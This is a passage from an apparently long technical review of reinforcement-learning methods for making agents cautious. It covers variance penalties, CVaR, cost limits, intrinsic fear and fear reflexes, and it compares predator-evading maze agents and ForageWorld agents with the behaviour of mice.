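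The fixed share also exaggerates some risks. Raising the number of captures in a batch from 14 to 256 multiplies the odds of capture in the training data by about 34. An action that leads straight to capture 1 time in 100 would then appear to do so about 1 time in 4. This distortion affects only dangers the agent can't foresee from its observations, such as a predator behind the next obstacle. If an action always ends in capture, sampling it more often doesn't make it look worse. Prioritised replay usually corrects for this bias by giving the oversampled steps less weight, but Han and colleagues do not describe a correction.

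The buffer's other change is to amplify negative experiences by a factor of 200, which most naturally means that a capture counts as −200 instead of −1. Smaller factors had little effect on behaviour, and larger ones slowed training without much benefit. In the break-even formula, the penalty $k$ rises from 1 to 200:

$$p \leq \frac{1-0.995^{7}}{1+200} \approx 0.00017$$

The agent should now accept a capture risk of at most about 0.017%, or 1 in 5,800, to save seven steps when a perfectly safe route is available. Before the change, it should have accepted up to about 1.7%.

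The penalty is so large that the agent may have little reason to cross at all. If capture ends the run, crossing has a positive expected return only when the risk of capture is below 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. At the mice's 14% risk, an average run would earn about −27 before discounting, while an agent that hid successfully until the time limit would earn 0. Once the agent expects a loss, discounting also stops favouring speed, because a later capture counts for less. An agent with accurate Q-values should therefore have been very willing to delay, unless it had found an almost perfectly safe route.

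The 50% share alone barely changed the agents' routes, but with the amplified penalty the agents took more varied paths and followed the walls more. They still did not wait as mice do, and spent much less time near the entrance.

This comes close to the missing control experiment, in which only the size of the penalty would change. It suggests the original penalty was not the only thing stopping the agents from waiting. They may still have had too little experience of waiting, or too little memory to benefit from it. The evidence is limited because Han and colleagues compare these agents using maps of where they went and do not report how often they waited or reached the goal.

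### Penalising surprise

Mice often pause before entering places where something unexpected might happen. Han and colleagues thought that an agent trained to avoid surprise might do the same, so they adapted a method from *SMiRL* (2019), short for Surprise Minimizing RL. The method is based on the idea that living things have to work to keep their surroundings orderly, and that an artificial agent with the same aim might develop useful behaviour. Burda and colleagues did the opposite with their Atari agents, rewarding them for surprise.

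In the original method, the agent builds a statistical model of the states it has visited during the current episode. Its reward is higher when the model considers its present state more likely:

$$r_t = \log p(s_t)$$

Training an agent to minimize surprise works best in unstable environments, where an agent that does nothing will soon meet something unexpected. In one of the *SMiRL* tests, pursuers chase the agent through a haunted house. Agents learned to accept unfamiliar states early on to escape, but only with an extra reward for exploration.

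Han and colleagues found it too costly and unreliable to estimate these probabilities in the maze. They instead measured how badly TD-MPC2's dynamics model predicted the next internal description, $z$. If the prediction $\hat z$ is the centre of a bell curve with a fixed width $\sigma$, then:

$$-\log p(z) = \frac{\lVert z-\hat z\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

A larger prediction error then means a less likely state. The researchers considered the error a good measure of surprise because it should jump when a predator suddenly comes into view.

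But the approximation may have removed the main reason to wait. The original method compares each state with earlier states in the same episode, so dashing through new places is more surprising than standing still. Under the approximation, a dash is unsurprising too once the model can predict where each move leads. The original reward, however, might have kept the agent at the entrance indefinitely.

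The agents trained to avoid surprise used the centre of the arena slightly more, but their main routes hardly changed and they did not wait at the entrance. When the researchers combined this method with the safety buffer, the agents' routes lost much of the variety that the buffer had produced.

Han and colleagues blame the method's equal penalty for every surprising change, including a move from danger to safety. This is plausible, but the haunted-house test shows that an agent can learn to accept a surprising move if it leads to a more predictable future. The maze agents may not have explored enough to learn this, or the approximation may have been at fault.

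The published formula also appears to contain an error. Han and colleagues define the added reward as $-\log p$, which is larger for less likely states, although they describe it as a penalty on those states. Their summary of the agent's overall objective has the same reversed sign. This is probably a misprint. If the program used the formula as printed, it rewarded surprise, and the experiment did not test surprise minimisation.

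### Penalising states where the choice matters

The researchers had noticed that when the predator appeared or came closer, the Q-values of different actions spread further apart. They used this spread to make a more selective penalty and subtracted it from the target that TD-MPC2 uses to update its Q-values:

$$r_t + \gamma\left[Q(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1})) - \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_{a}\,Q(s_{t+1},a)\right]$$

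Only the last term is new. It is a coefficient $\alpha$, which sets the strength of the penalty, times the variance of the Q-values of all the actions available in the next state, including bad ones the agent would never choose.

Suppose an agent can move either to a shelter or to a crossroads, with no immediate reward for either move. Each place offers two actions. In the shelter, both have a Q-value of 0.8. At the crossroads, one has a Q-value of 0.9, but the other leads into the predator and has a Q-value of −1.

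| | Shelter | Crossroads |
|---|---:|---:|
| Q-values of the two actions | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.9 and −1 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.90 |
| Standard target | 0.796 | 0.896 |
| Target with $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.796 | 0.806 |
| Target with $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0.796 | 0.716 |

The standard agent goes to the crossroads because it expects to choose the good action there. An agent with $\alpha$ at 0.2 goes to the shelter. The lower target also reduces the Q-values of earlier moves towards the crossroads, so the agent can learn to avoid it several steps in advance.

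To calculate the variance, Han and colleagues sampled 400 actions and estimated each one's Q-value with five neural networks. They found that coefficients between 0.1 and 0.2 gave the best balance between caution and completing the task. In the example, the agent's choice changes within that range.

The researchers also limited the variance to 1,000 to keep training stable. If rewards ranged only from −1 to +1, accurate Q-values could never have a variance above 1, so a limit of 1,000 makes much more sense if a capture counts as −200. The variance would then exceed the limit if 11 of the 400 sampled actions led straight to capture and the rest were worth about +1. The agent would lose 100 or 200 points, depending on $\alpha$, for entering a state with a few fatal options.

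If the predator chased an agent and the variance stayed near the limit, a penalty this large could make each step of dodging half as bad for the agent as capture, or equally bad. If capture ended the run, being caught at once might then bring a smaller total penalty than escaping, which is the reversal that Martin and colleagues described. Han and colleagues do not report that their agents sought capture, nor do they report a capture rate that would rule it out.

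### Does the spread of Q-values measure uncertainty or danger?

The variance measures how much the Q-values differ across actions, although Han and colleagues describe it as a measure of the agent's uncertainty. In the example, the variance at the crossroads is large even though the agent's value estimates there are exact. If every action instead gave an even chance of +1 or −1, the outcome would be highly uncertain, but the Q-values and their variance would all be 0. The penalty therefore differs from classic risk aversion, which responds to variation in the return from a single action.

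Some real uncertainty does enter the calculation, because the five networks can disagree about the same action. If $Q_i(s,a)$ is the estimate from network $i$, the variance of all 2,000 estimates has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \mathbb{E}_a\left[\mathrm{Var}_i\,Q_i(s,a)\right] + \mathrm{Var}_a\left[\mathbb{E}_i\,Q_i(s,a)\right]$$

The first term is the networks' average disagreement about each action, which reflects how little the agent knows. The second is the difference between actions after averaging the networks' estimates, and it remains even when the agent knows everything. Han and colleagues do not report how large each term was. They could find out by training one agent to be penalized only for the disagreement and another only for the difference between actions.

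The variance mainly measures how much the choice of action matters, so it is not a direct measure of danger either. If capture were certain whatever the agent did, every action would have nearly the same low Q-value and the variance would be close to zero. The variance would be high without any danger if one action led to a large prize and the others to nothing.

In this maze, large differences between actions happen to be a good guide to danger. Moving away from the goal usually causes only a short delay, whereas moving into the predator is much worse, so the differences are largest near the predator. In a task with large rewards, the same penalty could make an agent avoid good opportunities.

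### How mouse-like did the agents become?

The final agents, VP-TDMPC-2 (VP for "variance-penalized"), combined the variance penalty with the amplified memories of capture. The results below use the same measures as the original comparison.

| Measure | Mice | Standard agent | Modified agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Visitation overlap with mice | – | 20.9% | 86.1% |
| Runs with waiting at the start | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
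| Average episode length, in steps | 14.04 | 7.09 | 13.89 or 14.25 |
| Standard deviation of episode length | 10.40 | 1.77 | 6.24 |
| Success rate | 86% | about 80% | not reported |

The paper gives two different averages for the modified agents' episode length and doesn't explain the difference. Both are about twice the standard agent's average and close to the mice's. Before seeing the predator, the modified agents also approached the goal more slowly than the standard agent, at close to the mice's pace.

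The waiting is the most important change, because neither the heavier penalty nor the penalty for surprise had produced it. It shows that an agent can wait even if it plans only three steps ahead. Han and colleagues do not report results for the variance penalty without the amplified captures, so it is unclear whether the agents needed both.

The waiting figures do not establish the researchers' claim that the penalty encourages agents to gather information, as animals do when they assess risk. The penalty lowers the value of places where the predator might appear, so an agent could linger at the entrance just to avoid those places. To show that it was gathering information, the researchers would need to find that what it saw while waiting affected which route it took or when it left.

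The 86.1% overlap shows that the modified agents covered much more ground, but not that they moved like mice. Mice visited 77% of the arena, so an agent that wandered everywhere would score 77% if overlap means the area both visited divided by the area either visited, or 100% if it means the share of the mice's territory that the agent visited. The modified agents also followed the walls less closely.

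The modified agents' data also came from two separately trained agents, one with $\alpha$ at 0.1 and the other at 0.2. Combining them may exaggerate how much of the arena each agent covered and hide a difference in how often each one waited. If each agent made half of the runs, one could have waited about 65% of the time and the other never, and their combined rate would still be about 32%. Such a difference is plausible because the researchers say a stronger penalty can make agents too cautious and a weaker one can leave them prone to risk.

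Han and colleagues also chose the versions of the agents that performed best in validation tests, as they had for the standard agent. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results don't show how agents trained this way usually behave. They report that training was unstable and that cautious behaviour emerged only with particular settings. They chose some of those settings because the resulting agents were cautious, so the close match with the mice is weaker evidence than if they had fixed the settings in advance. They call the method a proof of concept, not a robust algorithm for general use.

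### Were the modified agents safer?

In a summary for non-specialists, Han and colleagues write that the new techniques led agents to take "safer paths". This claim has no direct support without a success rate for the modified agents. Waiting can help an agent avoid the predator, but it also gives the predator more time to find the agent. The standard agent failed in about 20% of its seven-step runs. If those failures were all captures and the risk per step stayed the same, the predator would catch it in about 36% of fourteen-step runs.

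The modified agents would therefore have to use the extra time well just to be as safe as the standard agent. Because they reach the goal later, they would need a success rate above about 81% to also earn more of the original reward. They may well have achieved this, since the mice succeeded in 86% of runs of about the same length, although the mice had the advantage of memory.

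## What other changes to reward or training make agents cautious?

Han and colleagues penalised large differences between Q-values, but researchers have tried many other ways to make agents cautious. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) reviews these methods alongside findings about animals. Some methods change what the agent maximises, for example by giving more weight to its worst runs or limiting harm. Others change how the agent behaves while it learns, for example by adding a tendency to withdraw from danger.

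### Judging an action by its worst outcomes

A standard agent judges an action by its average return, so good runs can make up for bad ones. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average over the worst runs only. The designer chooses a fraction $\alpha$, such as the worst 20% of runs, and the agent maximises its average return within that fraction:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{0}^{\alpha} \mathrm{VaR}_{x}(Z)\,dx$$

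Here $Z$ is the return of a run, which varies from one run to the next. The *value at risk*, $\mathrm{VaR}_{x}(Z)$, is the highest return among the worst fraction $x$ of runs. CVaR is the ordinary average when $\alpha$ is 1 and approaches the worst outcome as $\alpha$ shrinks towards 0.

Suppose a dash across the maze succeeds four times in five, which was the standard agents' success rate. Ignoring the short delay, the dash is worth +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, for an average of 0.6. A perfectly safe route that took 102 steps would also be worth 0.6, because discounting would have reduced the goal's value to that by the time the agent arrived.

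| Runs that count | Dash | Slow, safe route |
|---|---:|---:|
| All runs ($\alpha = 1$) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Worst half ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Worst fifth ($\alpha = 0.2$) | −1 | 0.6 |

A risk-neutral agent has no preference between the two routes, but an agent with any $\alpha$ below 1 takes the safe one. CVaR also avoids the odd preference for certain capture that penalising variance can produce, because certain capture has a CVaR of −1 for every $\alpha$ and the dash never scores lower.

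A single Q-value cannot distinguish the two routes, so the agent needs the distribution of its returns. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) describes *distributional reinforcement learning*, in which the agent learns a probability distribution over returns for each state and action. The distribution can be stored as a list of quantiles. With ten numbers, each representing a tenth of the runs, training would move two of the dash's numbers towards −1 and the other eight towards +1. The average of the lowest two is then the CVaR for the worst fifth of runs. Zhang and colleagues' D2AC already learns such a distribution, so it could be adapted to use CVaR.

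Whether a run ends up among the worst overall also depends on how much reward the agent has already collected. An agent that is far ahead can take a loss that would put another run among the worst. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) accounts for this by adding an extra quantity to the state that the agent uses to choose its actions. Earlier reward matters less in the maze, where the agent receives none until the run ends.

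Another approach is to collect many runs, discard the best ones and train on the rest. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) points out that with $\alpha$ at 0.05 this wastes 95% of the runs. The discarded runs may also be the ones in which the agent did something clever, a problem known as *blindness to success*. Training can stall if the remaining runs are all equally bad. In the maze, if one policy gets caught in 20% of runs and another in 14%, the worst 5% of runs would all be captures for both, so training would not favor the safer policy.

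Mead and colleagues instead keep every run but count any return above a cap $C$ as $C$. They prove that maximising the average capped return gives the best possible CVaR if $C$ equals the value at risk of the best policy. Since nobody knows that value in advance, their program estimates it from recent runs.

In one of Mead and colleagues' tests, a betting game, the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Staking everything each time gives the highest average, about 268 tokens, but leaves the agent with nothing in 74% of games. An agent trained on its worst fifth of games should stake less. It could also refuse to bet and keep its 16 tokens, so they set a minimum cap slightly above what an agent earns by doing nothing. They report that capping consistently outperformed the existing methods in their tests.

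Refusing to act is also the main danger of using CVaR in the maze. If a fraction $q$ of crossings ends in capture, and $\alpha$ is larger than $q$, a crossing has a CVaR of about $1 - 2q/\alpha$. An agent can get 0 by waiting safely until time runs out, so it should cross only if $\alpha$ is more than twice $q$. At the mice's 14% risk, an agent that considers only its worst fifth of runs should never leave the entrance, while one that considers its worst half should still cross. The second agent gains twice as much as a risk-neutral agent from reducing its risk from 20% to 14%.

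An agent can also be pessimistic about its own future choices. Mahajan and Seymour describe *β-pessimistic Q-learning*, which values the next state as a mixture of its best and worst actions:

$$V_{\beta}(s') = (1-\beta)\max_{a} Q(s',a) + \beta \min_{a} Q(s',a)$$

In the crossroads and shelter example, an agent with $\beta = 0.1$ values the crossroads at 0.71 and the shelter at 0.8, so it goes to the shelter, as it would under a strong enough variance penalty. Mahajan and Seymour report that Zorowitz and colleagues used the rule as a model of anxiety, because a person who expects to fail at avoiding a threat later will start to fear situations far from it.

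### Setting a limit on harm

A penalty for capture puts harm and reward on the same scale, so enough reward can justify any amount of harm. A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps them separate. The agent maximises its expected reward subject to a limit $b$ on its expected cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \leq b$$

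In the maze, the cost $c_t$ could be 1 for a capture and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected cost is then the probability of capture, which is close to how Geibel and Wysotzki define risk. Setting a limit also addresses their objection to penalties, because the designer specifies how often capture may happen and does not have to decide how bad it is.

A common way to solve the problem is the *primal-dual* method. The program trains the agent on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, raising $\lambda$ while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent is below it. In effect, it searches for the smallest penalty that keeps the agent within the limit. If the agent causes a lot of harm early in training, $\lambda$ can climb so high that the agent stops attempting the task, and $\lambda$ may then take a long time to fall.

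The limit applies to the average over many runs. If the safest crossing has a 14% risk of capture and the limit is 10%, the agent can meet the limit by crossing in 71% of runs and staying at the entrance in the others, provided the entrance is safe. Each crossing still carries a 14% risk. If the limit is zero, the agent can cross only if it finds a route with no risk.

A limit on average cost can also allow rare disasters. An accident with a cost of 100 that happens once in 1,000 runs adds only 0.1 to the expected cost, so a limit of 1 could allow it. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst runs. The same accident adds 10 to the average over the worst 1% of runs, so a CVaR limit of 1 would rule it out.

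The agent usually has to experience some harm to learn what causes it, so it may exceed the limit many times before learning to stay within it. The limit therefore protects whoever uses the trained agent more than it protects the agent during training. Mahajan and Seymour cite theoretical work showing that a stricter limit makes the agent learn about reward more slowly.

### Learning to fear the approach to danger

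An agent can forget a danger it has learned to avoid. As its policy improves, it has fewer accidents, and the old ones eventually drop out of its replay buffer. Its neural network then adjusts to the safe situations that fill the buffer, until the agent returns to the danger and has to learn to avoid it again. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) argues that a large penalty doesn't solve this problem, because the penalty disappears from the buffer along with the accident.

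They gave a DQN agent a second neural network, the *fear model*, which estimates the probability $F(s)$ that a state will lead to catastrophe within a few steps. The number of steps is called the *fear radius*. After each catastrophe, the program stores the states just before it in a permanent list of dangerous states, and it adds earlier states to a list of safe ones. It trains the fear model on equal numbers from both lists, then subtracts the model's estimate from the target for the agent's Q-values (the published formula omits the discount factor):

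$$r_t + \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a') - \lambda F(s_{t+1})$$

The agent receives a penalty for coming close to a catastrophe, even if the catastrophe doesn't happen. The *fear factor* $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

Lipton and colleagues tested this in a simple game, Adventure Seeker. The player moves left or right on a hill that slopes upwards to the right, and earns more the higher it stands. If it goes too far in either direction, it falls off and the run ends. A standard DQN agent soon learned to stay near the top without falling off, but with further training it came to always move right and kept falling off. With a fear radius of five steps and a fear factor of 40, every agent with a fear model stopped falling off within 14 runs.

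The radius has to be wide enough to give the agent time to escape. In Cart-Pole, a game where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a radius of five steps sometimes failed because the pole was already certain to fall when the fear model detected danger. Lipton and colleagues widened the radius to 20 steps. They also tried training an agent more often on catastrophes without a fear model, much as Han and colleagues did with their safety buffer, but this agent did no better than the standard one.

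A fear model did not always make agents safer. In three Atari games, Lipton and colleagues treated each lost life as a catastrophe. Agents with a fear model outscored standard agents in all three, but in Seaquest they died about as often as standard agents. Lipton and colleagues suggest that these agents may have found a way to trade lives for points.

Forgetting probably does not explain the captures in Han and colleagues' maze, because the predator still caught their agents often. But a fear model might have helped the agents recognise danger earlier. Lipton and colleagues assume, however, that the best policy rarely enters the danger zone. If it is there for at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, they prove that fear lowers the agent's average reward by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$. With a fear factor $\lambda$ of 40, this limit reaches 1, and so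 guarantees nothing, once the best policy spends one step in 40 in danger. A prey animal that has to cross a predator's territory may well spend more of its time in danger than that.

Intrinsic fear also requires the agent to experience some catastrophes first. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to teach fear from examples instead. Their agent had to walk along a simulated pavement to a goal, and stepping into the street ended the run without any penalty. Before training, the researchers gave a memory network 38 short sequences that approached the danger and 38 that did not. The agent then received a negative reward whenever its last few observations were similar enough to a dangerous sequence. An adjustable threshold set how similar they had to be.

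| Training method | Average run length (maximum 150 steps) |
|---|---:|
| No fear | 115.1 |
| Fear of single images | 60.8 |
| Fear of sequences, low threshold (0.25) | 128.7 |
| Fear of sequences, middle threshold (0.60) | 135.4 |
| Fear of sequences, high threshold (0.95) | 108.0 |

The agents with low and middle thresholds survived somewhat longer than the agent without fear, but they hardly ever reached the goal. No method in the table earned an average reward above 0.001, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that started from a policy already known to work. Some runs must still have ended in the street, since runs averaged fewer than 150 steps and the agents rarely finished the task. The examples therefore reduced the number of deaths needed for learning, but not to zero.

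The agent that feared single images did much worse, because its memory network always gave it at least a small negative reward. Sanchez and colleagues explain that this penalized the agent for staying alive, so it got the most reward by ending the run. Martin and colleagues described the same reversal.

### A fear reflex that fades with experience

Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, keep fear separate from the agent's ordinary values. Psychologists distinguish *instrumental* learning, in which an animal learns which actions pay off, from *Pavlovian* learning, in which a cue comes to trigger a fixed response such as drawing back. The model combines the two when the agent chooses an action:

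$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\omega)\,Q(s,a) + \omega\,\mathbf{1}[a \text{ is a withdrawal}]\,V_p(s)$$

Here $\rho(s,a)$ is the agent's tendency to take action $a$ in state $s$, $Q(s,a)$ is the usual Q-value, and $V_p(s)$ is the pain the agent expects in that state. The agent learns $V_p$ from punishments alone, so rewards cannot reduce it. The weight $\omega$ sets the strength of the reflex.

The researchers tested the model in small grid worlds where reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and each painful square carried a penalty of 0.1. One move in ten went in the wrong direction. Over 1,000 episodes, agents with $\omega$ fixed at 0.5 suffered less pain than purely instrumental agents but took more steps to reach the goal. With $\omega$ at 0.9, the reflex was so strong that the agents wandered instead of heading for the goal, and they took so long that they did badly on pain as well as speed.

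Mahajan and colleagues then let $\omega$ rise and fall with the size of the agent's recent prediction errors, so the reflex was strong at first and weakened as the agent became familiar with its world. This agent suffered almost as little pain as the one with $\omega$ at 0.5, and it reached the goal in far fewer steps. Its $\omega$ settled at 0.42 rather than zero because the random moves kept causing some prediction errors.

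Two features of the experiment weaken this result. The researchers tuned the flexible reflex separately for each grid world, and they claim only that some setting works well. They also had to tell the agent which moves count as withdrawal. To find these moves, they trained a separate policy in the same grid world using only punishments, as a stand-in for evolution. The reported pain seems to exclude any pain from that earlier training.

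Even a useful reflex can reduce the reward an agent earns. In a T-shaped maze, the agent could turn left for a reward of 0.1 or right for a reward of 1, but the right-hand path crossed painful squares that subtracted at least 0.5. After discounting, the right-hand goal was only slightly better, and a purely instrumental agent went to each about equally often. As the researchers strengthened the reflex, the agent chose the small reward more often. It also learned less about the value of the path to the large reward, because it rarely took that path.

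Mahajan and colleagues tested whether people have a flexible reflex by having 28 volunteers play a virtual reality game with jellyfish of four colours. On each of 240 trials, a player either touched the jellyfish or drew back, and might then get a painful electric shock. For two of the colours, the right choice led to a shock 20% of the time from the start. For the other two, the chance of a shock was 50% during the first half of the game whatever the player did, and the right choice reduced it to 20% in the second half.

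Players received 89 shocks on average. Random choices would have led to about 120, and a player who knew all the rules would have received about 66. A model with a flexible reflex fitted the players' choices and reaction times better than a model with a fixed one. However, direct measures of behaviour showed no statistically significant effect. Uncertainty also only decreased during the game, so a reflex that weakened for another reason, such as players getting used to the shocks, might look the same.

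Mahajan and colleagues do not claim that an agent needs a separate fear system, and note that heavier punishments might produce similar behaviour. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) extends the idea of a separate fear system to autonomous navigation, where the cues could include features of radio signals. Mahajan and Seymour describe related experiments in which a wheeled robot learned separate policies for reward and punishment, and early practice at avoiding pain helped it reach its goals later.

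### Why some mice stay timid

The methods above are designed to make agents cautious. In *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, Shen and Dayan (2025) instead built a reinforcement learning model to explain caution that mice already showed.

The data came from Akiti and colleagues (2022), who placed an unfamiliar object in an arena that 26 mice already knew. At first, every mouse approached with its nose towards the object and its tail behind, a cautious posture that goes with risk assessment. Many later let their tails come closer to the object than their noses, which the researchers took as a sign of confidence. Shen and Dayan classed 12 mice as brave because they became confident, visited the object often and then lost interest. Nine were timid and never made a confident approach. The other five became confident but kept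 visiting at a steady rate.

In the model, a mouse at the object imagines that a predator might detect it, although there was no predator in the experiment. The longer it stays, the greater the danger:

$$h_{\tau} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{\tau} (1-\theta_j)$$

Here $h_\tau$ is the chance of detection associated with staying $\tau$ steps, and $\theta_j$ is the extra hazard that step $j$ adds. The model mouse starts with a belief about each $\theta_j$ and revises it after every safe visit. A confident approach lets the mouse learn about the object faster but makes it less likely to escape if a predator appears. Its curiosity is also limited, running down while the mouse is at the object and recovering while it is away.

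The mouse maximises *nested CVaR*, which applies the focus on bad outcomes at every step instead of once to the whole run. A mouse with a low $\alpha$ acts as if detection and death were more likely than it believes.

A mouse's caution depends as much on how firmly it holds its initial belief about danger as on the belief itself. If two mice both expect a 25% hazard at first, one might hold that belief flexibly, as if it came from four earlier visits, and the other firmly, as if it came from 100. After ten safe visits, the first mouse's estimate would fall to about 7%, but the second's only to about 23%. In Shen and Dayan's model fits, brave mice had flexible beliefs and expected little danger from long visits, while timid mice had firm beliefs and expected more danger.

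Timid mice also learned less about whether long visits were safe, because they made only short ones. Their curiosity faded before they became confident, and they came back less often. Shen and Dayan call this *self-censoring*. Their model predicts that even the most timid mouse would eventually approach with confidence, but it might take a very long time.

This account explains why a mouse can avoid an object that has never hurt it, but does not show whether timid mice are risk averse. A low $\alpha$ and a strong expectation of danger produce almost the same behaviour, and Shen and Dayan could not separate them. They found that a model of risk-neutral mice fitted the data equally well if each mouse had its own beliefs about the hazard. A model of mice with identical beliefs and different values of $\alpha$ could not reproduce the full range of behaviour.

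A comparison with nine other mice, which already knew the object, supports the explanation based on beliefs. None of them was timid. The brave mice among them had a higher fitted $\alpha$ than the brave mice that met the object for the first time, which would be surprising if $\alpha$ measured a lasting temperament. The fitted $\alpha$ may partly reflect what the mice believed about the object.

The model has nine adjustable parameters for each mouse and fits averages over long phases of behaviour, so a good fit is not strong evidence that mice reason this way. Akiti and colleagues explain the same data without assuming that mice plan. In their account, mice start with different estimates of threat and update them through experience. Shen and Dayan suggest testing animals in a series of environments, because risk aversion would still affect behaviour after an animal had learned how dangerous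 each environment was.

The same ambiguity affects the comparison between mice and maze agents. A mouse that waits at the entrance may be more averse to the air puff than the agent is, or it may expect more danger. If the mouse expects more danger, changing the agent's risk aversion would make the agent behave more like the mouse without reproducing the cause of the mouse's caution.

### The price of caution

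The methods differ most in how much harm the agent has to experience before it becomes careful.

| Method | What the designer must supply | Harm needed for learning | When caution becomes paralysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | The share of worst runs that counts | Enough bad runs to estimate the worst outcomes | Every useful attempt has bad enough worst runs |
| Limit on cost | A measure of harm and a limit | Enough to estimate how often harm happens | No useful policy meets the limit |
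| Intrinsic fear | A way to recognise a catastrophe afterwards | At most 14 deaths per agent in Adventure Seeker | The task requires passing close to danger |
| Fear reflex | Withdrawal actions and a tuned strength | Some pain, plus any used to find the withdrawal actions | The reflex stays strong after the agent has learned |
| Belief about hazards | A starting belief and how firmly to hold it | None, in the mouse experiment | The agent never stays long enough to learn that it is safe |

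CVaR and cost limits need the least knowledge of the task but the most experience, and they need even more experience when dangers are rare. To be 95% confident that an agent gets caught in fewer than 1% of runs, a designer would need to see about 300 runs in a row without a capture. Doing that many runs is easy in a simulation but could be unacceptable for a robot that breaks when it fails.

Starting beliefs can make an agent careful before anything bad has happened. Mahajan and Seymour suggest that animals' fear of new things works this way, as if evolution had given unfamiliar situations a low initial value. A designer could similarly start an agent with low Q-values for places it has not visited. But low initial values discourage the visits that would correct them, so the agent could end up like the timid mice. It would need some source of curiosity to keep going back.

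None of these methods gives an agent a memory. Shen and Dayan's model mouse tracks how long it has stayed at the object and how many safe visits it has made, and both affect when it leaves. Without a similar record, a maze agent with a low $\alpha$ or a strict limit on captures might stay at the entrance longer, but it would have no basis for choosing when to leave.

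## Do agents avoid predators when reward depends on staying alive?

The methods above add caution to a task that rewards something else. A designer can instead make reward depend on staying alive. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built such a world, ForageWorld, and studied trained agents in it much as biologists study foraging animals. The agents learned to evade predators without a separate penalty for danger.

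### A world where living pays

ForageWorld is a grid of 96 by 96 squares, adapted from a test world called Craftax. Each episode has a new layout of lakes, obstacles and food patches. The agent starts in the middle and sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it, along with its health, food, water and energy levels. Lakes never run dry, but food comes from cows, which become scarce where the agent has been eating. The agent regains energy only by sleeping, and it can't move while asleep. Predators appear now and then near the food, more often at night, and chase the agent when they can see it. Hunger and severe thirst also reduce health, and the agent dies when its health reaches zero.

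At each step the agent receives:

$$R = 0.1 \times \left[1 + \mathrm{sign}(\text{health}-5) + \mathrm{sign}(\text{food}-5) + \mathrm{sign}(\text{drink}-5) + \mathrm{sign}(\text{energy}-5)\right]$$

The sign is +1 when the level is above 5 (half the maximum), 0 when it is exactly 5, and −1 when it is below 5. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of $R$ at every step forever is worth $R/(1-0.99) = 100R$.

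| Levels above half | Reward per step | Value if this lasted for ever |
|---|---:|---:|
| All four | 0.5 | 50 |
| Three | 0.3 | 30 |
| Two | 0.1 | 10 |
| One | −0.1 | −10 |
| None | −0.3 | −30 |

Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the reward is positive only when all four levels are above the threshold, but their formula also gives a positive reward when just two or three are.

The agent receives no reward after it dies. A healthy agent that dies after ten steps collects about 4.8 of a possible 50, so a nearby predator threatens nearly all the reward it could collect. The maze agents had much less future reward to lose. But ForageWorld's objective also gives little weight to rewards far in the future. An agent that dies after 500 steps has already collected more than 99% of the 50, so a danger that far off has little effect on the objective until it comes closer.

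The two tasks differ most in how much reward an agent loses by waiting. In the maze, each step of delay reduces the value of the goal by 0.5%. In ForageWorld, an agent with all its levels above half earns the full reward of 0.5 while standing still, so it has no reason to take a risk to save time.

That changes when it gets hungry. Suppose food has fallen below half, and the agent can either go past a predator to eat now or hide for $n$ steps and then eat safely. Hiding costs 0.2 per step. If the meal would restore full reward immediately, going now is better when the risk of death is:

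$$p \leq 0.4\,(1-0.99^{n})$$

For a wait of ten steps, this risk is 3.8%. A maze agent with a perfectly safe route available should accept only a 2.4% risk to save the same number of steps. A reward for staying alive therefore makes an agent's caution depend on its need, much as Ydenberg and Dill's theory predicts for a hungry animal, and doesn't make the agent more cautious in every situation.

### Memory and three billion steps of training

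The agents learned with *PPO* (proximal policy optimisation), which doesn't build a model of the world. PPO runs the current policy for a while, estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and makes the better actions more likely. In each update it maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(w_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A_t\right)\right]$$

$A_t$ is the action's advantage, or how much better the estimated outcome was than expected, and $w_t$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Once a successful action has become 20% more likely, making it even more likely no longer improves the objective. This stops the policy from changing too much after a few lucky runs.

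The agents' network also had a memory, a *gated recurrent unit* of 512 artificial neurons whose activity carries over from one step to the next and is updated by each new observation. A predator that has gone behind a rock can therefore still affect what the agent does. In the main experiments, the agents also learned to predict their position relative to where they started.

Training lasted three billion steps, 30,000 times as long as in the maze. It typically included hundreds of thousands of episodes, which implies an average life of 3,000 to 30,000 steps, including the short lives early in training. Episodes could last up to 100,000 steps, but even skilled agents usually died before then.

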